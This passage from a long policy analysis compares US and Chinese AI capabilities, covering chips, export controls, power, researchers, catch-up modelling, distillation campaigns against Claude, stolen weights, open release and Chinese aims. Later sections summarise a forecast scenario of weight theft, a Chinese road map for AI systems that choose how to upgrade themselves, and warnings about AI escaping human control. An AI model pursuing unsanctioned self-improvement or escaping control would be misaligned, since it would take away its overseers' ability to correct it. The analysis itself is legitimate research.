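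But Chinese customs agents received orders to block the chip. Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia hardware only for their operations abroad, while American conditions required the chips to stay inside China. The newsletter AI Central reports that the two sets of rules left Nvidia with no revenue from H200 sales to China by April. Beijing later made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, but in August the research firm TrendForce (2026) still thought successful shipments were highly uncertain. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to Washington for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in South-east Asia, about as much compute as China's rented supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without a decision.

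Beijing accepted a chip shortage now to create demand for Chinese chips later, which makes sense if it expects the contest to last well into the 2030s. A model in which each country gathers as many chips as it can by 2027 doesn't fit this choice.

### What limits Chinese chipmakers

The first limit is lithography. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC is stuck at the 7-nanometre generation because it lacks extreme ultraviolet machines, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Leading manufacturers reached that generation in 2018. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith said Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the difference could reach 17 times by 2027.

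SMIC also can't make enough of these weaker chips. It plans to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026, but it struggles to get good chipmaking tools, and Epoch AI noted in 2025 that Chinese AI chips had many defects.

The third limit is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI considers this the main obstacle to higher output. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun producing a generation of this memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output works. Supply could improve quickly, though, because raising the working share to 80 percent would quadruple usable output without new machines.

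CFR estimated Huawei's total output using assumptions it called very aggressive. CFR's figure for chips made in 2025 was double the highest public estimate.

| Year | Huawei AI chips assumed | Computing power as a share of Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 2% |

Huawei's share is projected to halve to 2 percent in 2027, even though it makes twice as many chips. That requires Nvidia's output of computing power to grow about fourfold in one year, or by more if Huawei's chips improve. If Nvidia grows more slowly, Huawei's share will be higher than 2 percent, though still tiny. For 2026, ServerNews reports a similar estimate from Epoch AI of just under 4 percent.

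### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics of export controls argue that the controls push China to build a chip industry that would make them useless. When Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips, they had little reason to put up with Huawei's software and faults. Now they have to, and Huawei gets the revenue and experience it needs to improve. Zhang Yi, who runs a technology research firm in China, told The Straits Times that the change would become "irreversible" once Chinese hardware and software worked well together.

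Companies appear to be switching to Chinese chips. Huawei's share of China's market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on chips made by its own subsidiary. Huawei has also brought forward a new training chip by nine months, to early 2027. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90 percent of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025.

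Market share is a poor measure of success here, because it also rises when imports fall. Suppose Chinese companies buy 100 units of compute in a year, 40 of them made in China. If imports then fall from 60 units to 5 and Chinese output doesn't change, the Chinese share rises from 40 to 89 percent while the total supply falls by more than half.

Anthropic argues that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls, through programmes such as Made in China 2025. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow the country's drive for self-sufficiency. Anthropic wants tighter controls and chose its evidence accordingly, but Beijing's treatment of the H200 supports the first point, because a government that turns away good foreign chips would have protected its own chipmakers even without American controls.

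The critics are probably right about demand, but controls on chipmaking equipment restrict supply, and Chinese factories already have more orders than they can fill. For the next few years, the controls almost certainly deprive China of more compute than they create. The critics have a stronger case over ten or fifteen years, because engineers who keep working on the same machines and memory chips tend to solve their problems eventually.

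### Has China pooled its chips?

China has not publicly begun to gather two-thirds of its chips into one national effort, which the AI Futures Project assumed it would do from 2026. Chinese officials counted 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each in September 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). The leading developers still train competing models.

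Beijing does want to connect its data centres. RAND's *China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI* (2025) describes a planned national network to pool public and private computing, and the current five-year plan makes it a priority. A trial platform is already running. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that it can assign work to 110,000 petaflops of computing power, out of 1.59 million in the country at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and an H100 manages about one in the arithmetic usual for training.)

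That is 7 percent of China's total compute, compared with the 67 percent in the forecast. This compute is spread over many sites and serves industry, science and government, so it couldn't all be used for one model. If it could, and China had 15 percent of the world's compute, the project would have about 1 percent of the world's total. That is no more than DeepSeek had in the AI Futures Project's figures, and the leading American company would have 15 to 20 times as much.

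China's plans for new compute don't suggest one giant research project either. A senior official at a state research centre expects about 10,000 exaflops of AI computing power by 2030, with 85 percent of it running finished models. If he is using the same units, the remaining 15 percent would equal about 1.5 million H100s, slightly less than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

A forecast for 2027 should now assume little pooling in China, which makes the largest American project's advantage over the largest Chinese one much bigger than the 1.5 or 2 to 1 in the original forecast. Beijing could still change course, and the new American rule gives it a reason to, since Moonshot and DeepSeek may soon need chips that only larger companies or the state can provide. These figures might also miss a secret project.

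### Researchers

China is much stronger in AI researchers than in chips. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees there, and more and more of them are staying to work, according to 80,000 Hours.

Fewer AI researchers and engineers are also moving to the United States. SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* cites a Stanford finding that the number moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, including an 80 percent fall in 2025 alone. If 100 people moved in 2017, about 55 moved in 2024 and 11 in 2025. These figures count arrivals from all countries, so they don't show that researchers already in America are leaving. American labs still attract Chinese researchers, and Wang says access to far more compute is part of the reason.

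A long chip shortage could also reduce China's advantage in talent. A Shanghai investor told Hindustan Times that top engineers might change jobs or leave China if they couldn't get enough computing power.

### Electricity

Wang reports for the Hoover Institution that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, ten times as much as the United States. China also has 39 nuclear power plants under construction, while America has none. The capacity figure somewhat overstates China's lead, because much of the new capacity is solar and wind, which run only part of the time. But China needs little of that power for AI. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 4.6 million of them would need between 6 and 7 gigawatts. Chinese chips that used three times as much power for the same work would need about 19 gigawatts, and China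 added more than 540 gigawatts of capacity in 2025.

China's cheap, plentiful electricity lets it run less efficient chips, as long as it can make them. A data-centre campus in Inner Mongolia with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts could run about 1.4 million H100s, which would provide more computing power than all the Chinese-made AI chips in ChinaTalk's April count. China has enough electricity for several such sites but lacks the advanced chips to fill them.

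The United States, by contrast, could run short of power. The International Energy Agency expects American data centres to use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 49 gigawatts, while the country added 54 gigawatts of power capacity of all kinds in 2025. Even if American companies find enough power through 2028, as the AI Futures Project expects, a shortage could slow them by the early 2030s.

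### How the date changes the answer

If AI takes over most AI research in 2027 or 2028, China won't have time to use its strengths. New chip factories take years to build, so the chips that matter are already in data centres or on order. Without more chips, China's spare electricity and researchers would add little.

Suppose China loses its rented and smuggled chips, so that the United States has 13 times as much compute in 2027, and that China's compute then grows 2.5-fold a year while American compute doubles each year. In the last column, an electricity shortage cuts American growth to 1.5-fold a year from 2030.

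| Year | US advantage if its compute keeps doubling | US advantage if power runs short |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 13 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| 2028 | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 2030 | 6.7 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |
| 2032 | 4.3 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 2034 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 |

Even if China grows very fast, 2028 looks much like 2027. By 2034 the ratio depends mainly on whether America has run short of power, and in the last column China is slightly ahead. China would also have had seven more years to benefit from its researchers, if people were still doing most of the research.

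China's growth rate in this example is generous. Its AI computing power grew about 2.5 times in the year to September 2026, but Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports an industry forecast of about 50 percent a year through 2030. If that is right and the United States keeps doubling its computing power every year, the US lead would grow from 13 to 1 in 2027 to about 31 to 1 in 2030. A later date therefore helps China only if SMIC and CXMT can increase their output much faster than the industry expects.

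## What copying and open release do to a lead

A shortage of chips slows a country's own research, but it does less harm if the country can copy what its rival has worked out. Chinese developers learn from American ones in several ways, some open and some disputed. They also publish much of their own work, which lets Americans learn from them. A model of the race needs a term for how well each country can copy the other, because the same advantage in chips can produce a lead of six months or two years depending on that term.

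### A catch-up equation

Gan's catch-up formula can also show how long a lag lasts while the leader keeps moving. With f for the follower's own monthly research and k for the fraction of the capability gap it copies each month:

follower's monthly progress = f + k × gap

If the leader gains g a month, and g is larger than the follower's progress, the gap grows. But a larger gap gives the follower more to copy, so the follower speeds up until it matches the leader's pace. From then on the gap stays at (g − f) / k. Dividing by g turns it into time:

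steady lag = (g − f) / (k × g)

The table uses invented numbers to show how the equation behaves. One unit of progress is what the leader achieves in a month at its present pace. In the first row, the follower's own research runs at half that pace, and copying closes a twelfth of the gap each month.

| What changes | g | f | k | Steady gap | Steady lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 1/12 | 6 | 6 months |
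| Copying works half as well | 1 | 0.5 | 1/24 | 12 | 12 months |
| Copying works a quarter as well | 1 | 0.5 | 1/48 | 24 | 24 months |
| Only the leader's research triples in speed | 3 | 0.5 | 1/12 | 30 | 10 months |
| Both sides' research triples in speed | 3 | 1.5 | 1/12 | 18 | 6 months |

Making copying half as effective lengthens the follower's lag more than tripling the leader's speed does. However fast the leader becomes, the lag in this equation can't exceed 1/k, which is 12 months here. This counts against the expectation that automated research will carry the leader years ahead, although the capability gap still grows fivefold in the fourth row.

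The limit depends on the follower copying the same fraction of the gap however large the gap gets, and that assumption may well be wrong. In the fourth row, the follower would have to copy 2.5 units a month, five times what it discovers for itself. Copying takes chips, staff and training runs, so there is probably a ceiling. If the follower could copy at most 1 unit a month, it would advance 1.5 units a month while the leader advanced 3. The lag would eventually grow by half a month every month, with no limit.

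### Is a lead of 12 to 24 months within reach?

Anthropic hopes that better policy could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In the table, a lead that long requires cutting copying by between half and three-quarters. But the table shows only the lag's final value, which it reaches slowly. If copying becomes less effective today and the lag starts at six months, the equation gives these results.

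| Change in copying | Lag after two years | Lag in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Works half as well | 9.8 months | 12 months |
| Works a quarter as well | 13.1 months | 24 months |
| Stops completely | 18 months | No limit |

If all copying stopped, a follower now six months behind would, after two years, lag by six months plus 24 months times the share of its progress that comes from copying today. The lag would be 12 months if that share were one quarter and 24 months if it were three quarters. Gan's illustrative figure for such a follower was about 80 percent, which would give a lag of about 25 months.

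Anthropic's range is therefore possible, but its upper half is hard to reach. Copying would have to supply at least half of Chinese progress now, and nearly all of that copying would have to stop, including reading papers. The US government can act on only some of these forms of copying.

Tighter chip controls could make up part of the difference. Anthropic argues that distillation takes a minimum amount of compute, so a shortage of chips would slow a follower's copying as well as its research. If controls cut both f and k by a fifth, the steady lag would rise from six months to nine.

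### What distillation passes on

In distillation, a student model learns from the answers of a stronger teacher model. A Reuters review, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents on the practice. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Later projects used OpenAI models to write training material in other languages and to plan how several AI agents should divide a programming task.

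A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese companies short of compute because they can train repeatedly on an American model's single answer to a difficult question. American models can also grade responses. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek used Claude this way, which gave it a scoring system for reinforcement learning that it didn't have to build.

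Distillation passes on selected skills, such as reasoning through problems or using software tools, but not the teacher's full ability or its safeguards. Developers still need advanced chips, because the student must already be a capable model and still needs training. The Shanghai researchers also warned that developers who rely too much on distillation may stop innovating and come to depend on other people's breakthroughs. Similarly, in the equation, a follower has nothing left to copy once the gap has closed.

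It is less clear whether distillation passes on skills that the teacher refuses to demonstrate. The Decoder's explanation for Kimi K3's weak cyber scores assumes that it doesn't. But Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that, in its own experiments, it found the opposite. A distilled model can help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied exchanges contain little on those subjects, the company says, because better reasoning helps with nearly every task. Both could be partly right, since better general reasoning might raise a student's cyber skills somewhat and still leave it far below a teacher that has practised writing exploits, which is roughly where K3 stood.

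Copying of this kind can begin almost at once. While MiniMax was collecting data, Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The follower then needs much longer to train, test and release its own model.

A leader can delay distillation by keeping its best models to itself. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. If the follower can copy only models that are at least d months old, the equation becomes

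steady lag = (g − f) / (k × g) + d

so each month of delay adds a month to the true lag. With the starting numbers, a leader that holds every model back for four months is ten months ahead instead of six. It also gives up four months of sales on each model.

### How strong is the evidence?

American developers have accused Chinese companies of collecting their models' outputs on an increasing scale. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but in February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's answers anyway. Lawfare reported that Anthropic told lawmakers about Alibaba a few months later. By September, Anthropic had identified campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February.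 All the counts in the table are Anthropic's. NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* reported the DeepSeek figure for July.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Disclosed February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Disclosed February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Disclosed February 2026 |
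| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |

The two counts for Alibaba overlap, so they shouldn't be added. Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers to help train three generations of Qwen models.

These counts are evidence of effort and intent, but they don't measure how much a Chinese model improved, so an analyst can infer very little about k from them. The Shanghai project needed only about 5,000 answers. Alibaba's total is some 30,000 times larger, but no one would expect 30,000 times the benefit. Anthropic says that in its own research, large gains took fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

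The Decoder reported in the summer that the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable for K3. The government's most comprehensive report followed on 8 September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

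The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the strategy, but a company can put great effort into something that supplies a fifth of its progress. They also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5 came out that August. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, though GPT-5 would still fall outside the period they give. The mistake doesn't make the main accusation false, but it is a reason not to rely on their account of which answers were used to train which model.

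Beijing calls the accusations unfounded, says that many AI companies use distillation, and accuses Washington of seeking a monopoly, according to The Korea Times. Chinese officials were slightly more accommodating in private. At a July meeting in Chengdu, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no firm commitments. China has also reportedly begun investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, after Anthropic said that both had passed their users' requests to Claude without telling the users. Those investigations concern users' data rather than copying, but they fit poorly with Beijing's claim that the accusations are unfounded.

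Both governments are right that distillation is common. It isn't illegal in itself, and American laboratories routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, and Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that large covert distillation campaigns are illegal.

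Sources disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains, which is the key question for a model of the race. The same US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Kimi K3 is the strongest counterexample to the view that distillation explains nearly everything. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that K3's results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", The Decoder reported. That was a first reaction, not an analysis, but there are reasons to agree. Moonshot had to design and train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters before another model's answers could refine it. The three agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data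 from Claude Fable 5 for K3, but Fable 5 had been out for only weeks when K3 appeared in July, so its answers could have shaped only the last stages of training. Still, Moonshot had been collecting answers from older Claude models for much longer, so distillation probably contributed, perhaps a good deal, to K3's coding and tool use.

Cutting off distillation might also do less lasting damage than distillation's share of progress suggests. The newsletter Interconnect argues that the loss would be a temporary setback, worst for independent laboratories such as Moonshot and milder for large companies with plenty of their own data. If Chinese developers wanted training data badly enough, Chinese suppliers would start producing it, as American suppliers already do for American laboratories. In the equation, halving the effectiveness of copying, k, would move the lag towards 12 months, but if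 the follower's own research, f, then rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the lag would return to six.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights immediately gets the whole model, including abilities its developer had hidden behind safeguards, without paying for training. But the weights don't include the training data, the training code or the records of failed experiments, and the thief still needs chips to run the model.

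Theft therefore raises the follower's level once but doesn't change k. In the starting example, a follower that stole the leader's latest model would catch up that day. Its own methods would be no better, so the lag would grow back to 2.4 months after six months, 3.8 months after a year and 5.2 months after two years. To stay level, the follower would have to keep stealing. Stealing the recipe for training a model could help for longer, because the follower could use it to build its next model.

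Automated research makes a stolen model more valuable, because the model can work on its own successor and so raises f. In *AI 2027*, China steals the weights for this reason when it is falling behind in software. The theft also has a drawback, since the US government discovers it and tightens its control of OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project judges that no American AI project is on track to be secure against theft by a foreign government by 2027. A thief with half the leader's chips could run only half as many automated researchers, so the leader would start to pull away again, but it would have lost months of its lead when they mattered most.

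### Papers and people

Published papers describe ideas that work, which saves readers from repeating many of the experiments that failed, but they usually leave out the data and much of the practical detail. Even a company that publishes nothing can show rivals that an approach works by releasing a product. After OpenAI released a model that reasoned in steps, every rival knew the approach was worth pursuing.

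So far, the largest ideas have mostly spread from developers with many chips to developers with few. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three from OpenAI and Google: today's transformer-based language models, scaling laws (the regular relationship between compute and performance) and reasoning models. According to the essay, there is no reason to expect laboratories short of compute to make such discoveries faster, and they are more likely to be slower. If that is right, a follower's chances depend more on k than on f.

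New hires can bring knowledge that papers omit, such as which promising ideas failed and how to rescue a large training run that is failing. They can't legally bring their former employer's chips or code. Hiring has mostly favoured the United States. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring therefore probably adds more to g than to k. That could change, as fewer researchers now move to America, and a handful who return to China from the right teams might matter more than the averages suggest.

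### American models as research tools

A Chinese developer can also use an American model to do engineering and research for it, whereas in distillation it collects the model's outputs as training examples. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to create reinforcement learning environments, research new model designs and help build its internal systems for developing models. The three US agencies say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software.

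This channel raises f and also supplies some compute, because Claude runs on chips in someone else's data centre. A follower short of chips could rent an American model to do its programming and save its own chips for experiments, which would still have to run on its own hardware.

This may become the most important channel as AI takes over more research. If automated researchers triple the leader's speed and the follower can buy access to them, the follower's speed also triples and the lag stays at six months, as in the last row of the first table. If the leader keeps its best research systems in-house and sells only weaker ones, the follower's research speed might only double, to 1, and the lag would rise to eight months. If the follower gets no access at all, the lag rises to ten months.

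Using Claude to write code is also the easiest channel to interrupt, because a company that depends on it loses that help as soon as it loses access. Cutting off access does not undo what a company has already gained by training on Claude's answers.

### Where open weights belong in a model of the race

Any developer with enough chips, in either country, can start from the best open model instead of training its own from scratch. *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American laboratory that trained the base of its Inkling model independently but used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the next stage. Thinking Machines could do this lawfully, whereas the terms for GPT and Claude forbid the equivalent. Sequoia describes abilities allegedly passing from American models to Chinese ones without permission,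 then returning to Western companies through open weights.

Open release also makes it harder to stop distillation. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the strongest open models can now serve as teachers, so a developer no longer needs Claude or GPT. If one laboratory did copy an American model, every laboratory that distills its open model also benefits, and American companies can't prevent this by blocking accounts.

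But a company that wants thousands of automated researchers needs the same hardware to run them whether it trained the model or downloaded it. Whether a model of the race should include open weights therefore depends on what counts as winning.

If the winner is the first country to automate AI research or reach superintelligence, the best reason to leave open weights out of a model of the race is that the leader doesn't use them. Its own AI models are better, and open weights don't affect the chips that decide the outcome. The best reason to include them is that they could reduce the leader's revenue. Dean Ball, the OpenAI strategist, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because free competitors discourage investment in AI. If they cut the leader's revenue enough to slow its research by a tenth, while the follower's own research stayed the same, the steady lag in the starting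 example would fall from 6 months to 5.3. But Ball's employer sells closed models, and a chip-buying boom has continued as open models have improved, so the effect may be small. A model of this kind of race should include open weights in the starting level of every project except the leader's and in the leader's income, but shouldn't count them as research capacity.

If use across the economy decides the race, the case for including open weights is much stronger. A free model that a factory can run and adapt on its own machines removes several obstacles to using AI. But the model is free to American and Chinese firms alike, and if firms in both countries adopt it equally, both countries grow richer and neither gains on the other. An adoption model should therefore include open weights, but as a benefit to any country with the chips and engineers to use them, not to China alone.

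Open weights are among the most important parts of the contest for anyone who cares most about sales and influence abroad, because developers around the world build on Chinese models and get used to their tools. Sceptics reply that downloads bring in little money and give the company that released the model little control, since users can change the model or switch to another. Anthropic says businesses use Chinese open models less than closed frontier ones, although it has an interest in saying so. Governments can also limit this influence. Ball expects Washington to discourage regulated American companies from using Chinese models by raising official doubts about their safety, without banning them.

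If the race is defined in military terms and only the two countries are considered, open release changes nothing, because China's armed forces could use a Chinese laboratory's best model whether or not the public can download it. The case for including open release is that a leader's advantage lasts only while others lack the same tools. Once a model that can attack computer networks is public, criminals and smaller states have it too, and no one can recall it. UK AISI describes this as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". That risk falls on both countries, so a game-theoretic model should count it as a shared danger, not as part of either player's strength.

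### Why Chinese laboratories release weights, and why they might stop

Ball gives the most explicit account of why Beijing allows open release. He attributes about 75 percent of it to strategic blindness, meaning that the Communist Party doesn't see AI as an existential danger. He attributes the rest to a shortage of chips for serving customers, which would make open release an unintended result of American export controls. He adds that the companies know hardly anyone would pay for a Chinese model behind the frontier.

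His percentage is a guess, and he works for a competitor. The point about chips is the most persuasive, because a lack of compute forced Moonshot to pause new subscriptions soon after K3's launch. A company that can't serve its existing customers loses less by letting others run its model.

Beijing may welcome open weights for industrial reasons, and not because it fails to see the more distant dangers. In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies published a package of policies for AI in manufacturing that supports training, fine-tuning and distilling models for industrial use, according to Reuters. A government that wants small, cheap models in thousands of factories has a good reason to welcome open weights.

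Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories "seem to be moving away from open source" and keeping their best models proprietary. It linked this to investors' worries about how the companies will make money, but gave no examples. Two months later, Moonshot released the weights of K3, its best model and then the strongest open model in the world. Some companies may be moving away from open release, but the shift was far from general in mid-2026.

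If Ball is right that nobody pays for models behind the frontier, a laboratory that gets close to the frontier has more to gain by closing its model and charging for it. K3's higher price suggests that Moonshot already thinks customers will pay. But the American rule on rented compute encourages open release, because a laboratory with fewer chips can serve fewer customers itself.

If the best Chinese models become closed, each Chinese laboratory will learn less from the others and have to repeat more of their experiments. American developers will lose a free source of methods and training data. Outsiders who measure China's progress by its open models will start to overestimate the American lead.

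## What China is trying to build, and what each side believes

In most models of the race, both countries pursue the same goal. If the Chinese government mainly wants to use AI in factories and hospitals, those models overstate how much of its compute China will devote to automated research, and American officials may be rushing to beat a rival with a different goal. Chinese companies may also have different goals from their government, so the evidence on each has to be considered separately.

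### The case that China is in a different race

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched a programme called AI Plus. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, the programme's targets are for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 percent penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, in fields from manufacturing and logistics to medicine, education and government. Both targets measure how widely AI is used, so China could meet them with models a year behind the best American ones.

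Officials also report progress by how widely AI is used. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) reports that over 30 percent of the country's larger manufacturers have adopted AI and over 600 million people use generative AI. The figures come from a state newspaper and don't use the same measure as the targets, so they can't show whether China is on schedule.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race to superintelligence is largely a Western story. He says American executives and officials have little evidence for describing China as sprinting towards AGI, but that the story could come true if Beijing responds to it. Although he doubts this claim about China, he calls it plausible that AI could at some point let a leader hold its advantage indefinitely, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines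 on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025).

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The American statements they collect are much blunter. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and Donald Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

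The Chinese reaction to *AI 2027* is a smaller clue to whether Beijing treats AGI as a national security priority. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine articles, videos and discussions from April 2025. One article, which ran on two mainstream news sites, reprinted the scenario's timeline with every reference to China removed. But the scenario's website, which describes a coup against the Communist Party, stayed open to Chinese readers. The analysts reasoned that if Beijing treated AGI as a national security priority, censors would block such forecasts more consistently and officials would supply an approved line. This evidence is weak because hardly anyone in China was reading about the scenario and censors care most about material that could mobilise crowds.

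A government can be very ambitious about AI without wanting superintelligence. The newsletter Sinification, introducing Di's *China's AI Strategy*, says China's leadership favours practical uses, but also that Xi Jinping has a "messianic" belief that AI can fix all the country's problems.

### What the laboratories want

The evidence that China wants more than AI applications comes mostly from companies and researchers. Alibaba publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence in 2025, and CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) presents this as a challenge to the applications-only view. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads development of Xiaomi's MiMo models, predicted that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. She was speaking to policymakers and investors at a state-backed forum, according to *China races against US for AI's holy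 grail* (Chow, 2026).

In September researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere published a road map to recursive self-improvement, titled "The Last AI Built by Humans". CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes its five stages. At first an AI system carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed. Next it chooses how to upgrade itself. Later it works out what new information or experience it needs, and keeps adapting after release. In the last stage it improves the methods used to improve AI. The gains have to persist and pass to successor systems, so a chatbot correcting one of its own answers doesn't count as recursive self-improvement.

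The researchers argue that automating AI research could give a developer a competitive advantage, which is the first half of the AI Futures Project's argument. They give no timetable, but they expect software engineering to move through the stages sooner than robotics or scientific discovery.

Some companies have begun to spend money on the idea. Z.ai said in September that about 60 percent of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising would go to its next GLM models and its "fully self-training system". That is at most $3 billion, and Z.ai didn't say how it would be split between the two. MiniMax's researchers reported that their 2.7 model could run reinforcement-learning experiments, update its own memory, build up skills and feed that experience back into its learning. They described what the model can do but didn't measure how much it speeds up MiniMax's research. There is still no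 equivalent for Chinese laboratories of Anthropic's estimate of the share of research that Claude leads.

A company can also want to automate research without sharing the American laboratories' goals. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Tencent's chief AI scientist, for example, calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". A company could pursue it simply to cut development costs.

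The same scientist, Yao Shunyu, had doubts about Chinese researchers' willingness to take risks. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates his remarks at a Beijing conference in January, where he said that Chinese teams could work out almost anything within months once someone had proved it possible, but that few people would risk working on a problem nobody had solved. If he is right, Chinese laboratories will choose to follow in the race, pursuing automated research hardest after an American company has shown that it works.

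### What the state directs

Laboratories and the state are not clearly separate in China. The Shanghai laboratory behind the road map is state-backed, and Tsinghua is a public university, so public money already supports work on AI self-improvement. Senior officials have had the idea explained to them in person, so Beijing is aware of it.

But paying for research is a much weaker commitment than directing a national project. Beijing has not pooled the country's chips for such a project, and it has not taken all the Nvidia chips it could have bought. Its other aims can also conflict with those of the laboratories. At a state-organised internet conference in November 2025, Chen Deli of DeepSeek said that AI might eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years, and that the revolution's success could be measured by whether it replaced the vast majority of them. Beijing is unlikely to adopt that measure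 because it depends on social stability.

The evidence best supports a model with several Chinese projects, each short of chips and with goals close to those of American laboratories, under a government whose first priority is AI adoption. Together they are a weaker opponent than DeepCent in *AI 2027*, but that could change quickly. If a Chinese company automated AI research, the government could take it over and give it more chips, even without having planned to.

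### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published a warning about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Many American AI researchers have a similar fear. Readers disagreed about what it meant that *Qiushi* had published the warning.

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, since it didn't call for AI development to slow down. The meaning of the key term, 智能爆发, is also uncertain. Some Chinese readers take it more loosely as a "burst" of intelligence, which could mean rapid progress rather than a runaway loop.

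The warning had precedents. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview headlined "Better slow than sorry", in which Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences urged caution over superintelligence. Policymakers had also been preparing for AI that escapes human control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). But the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), thinks Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart.

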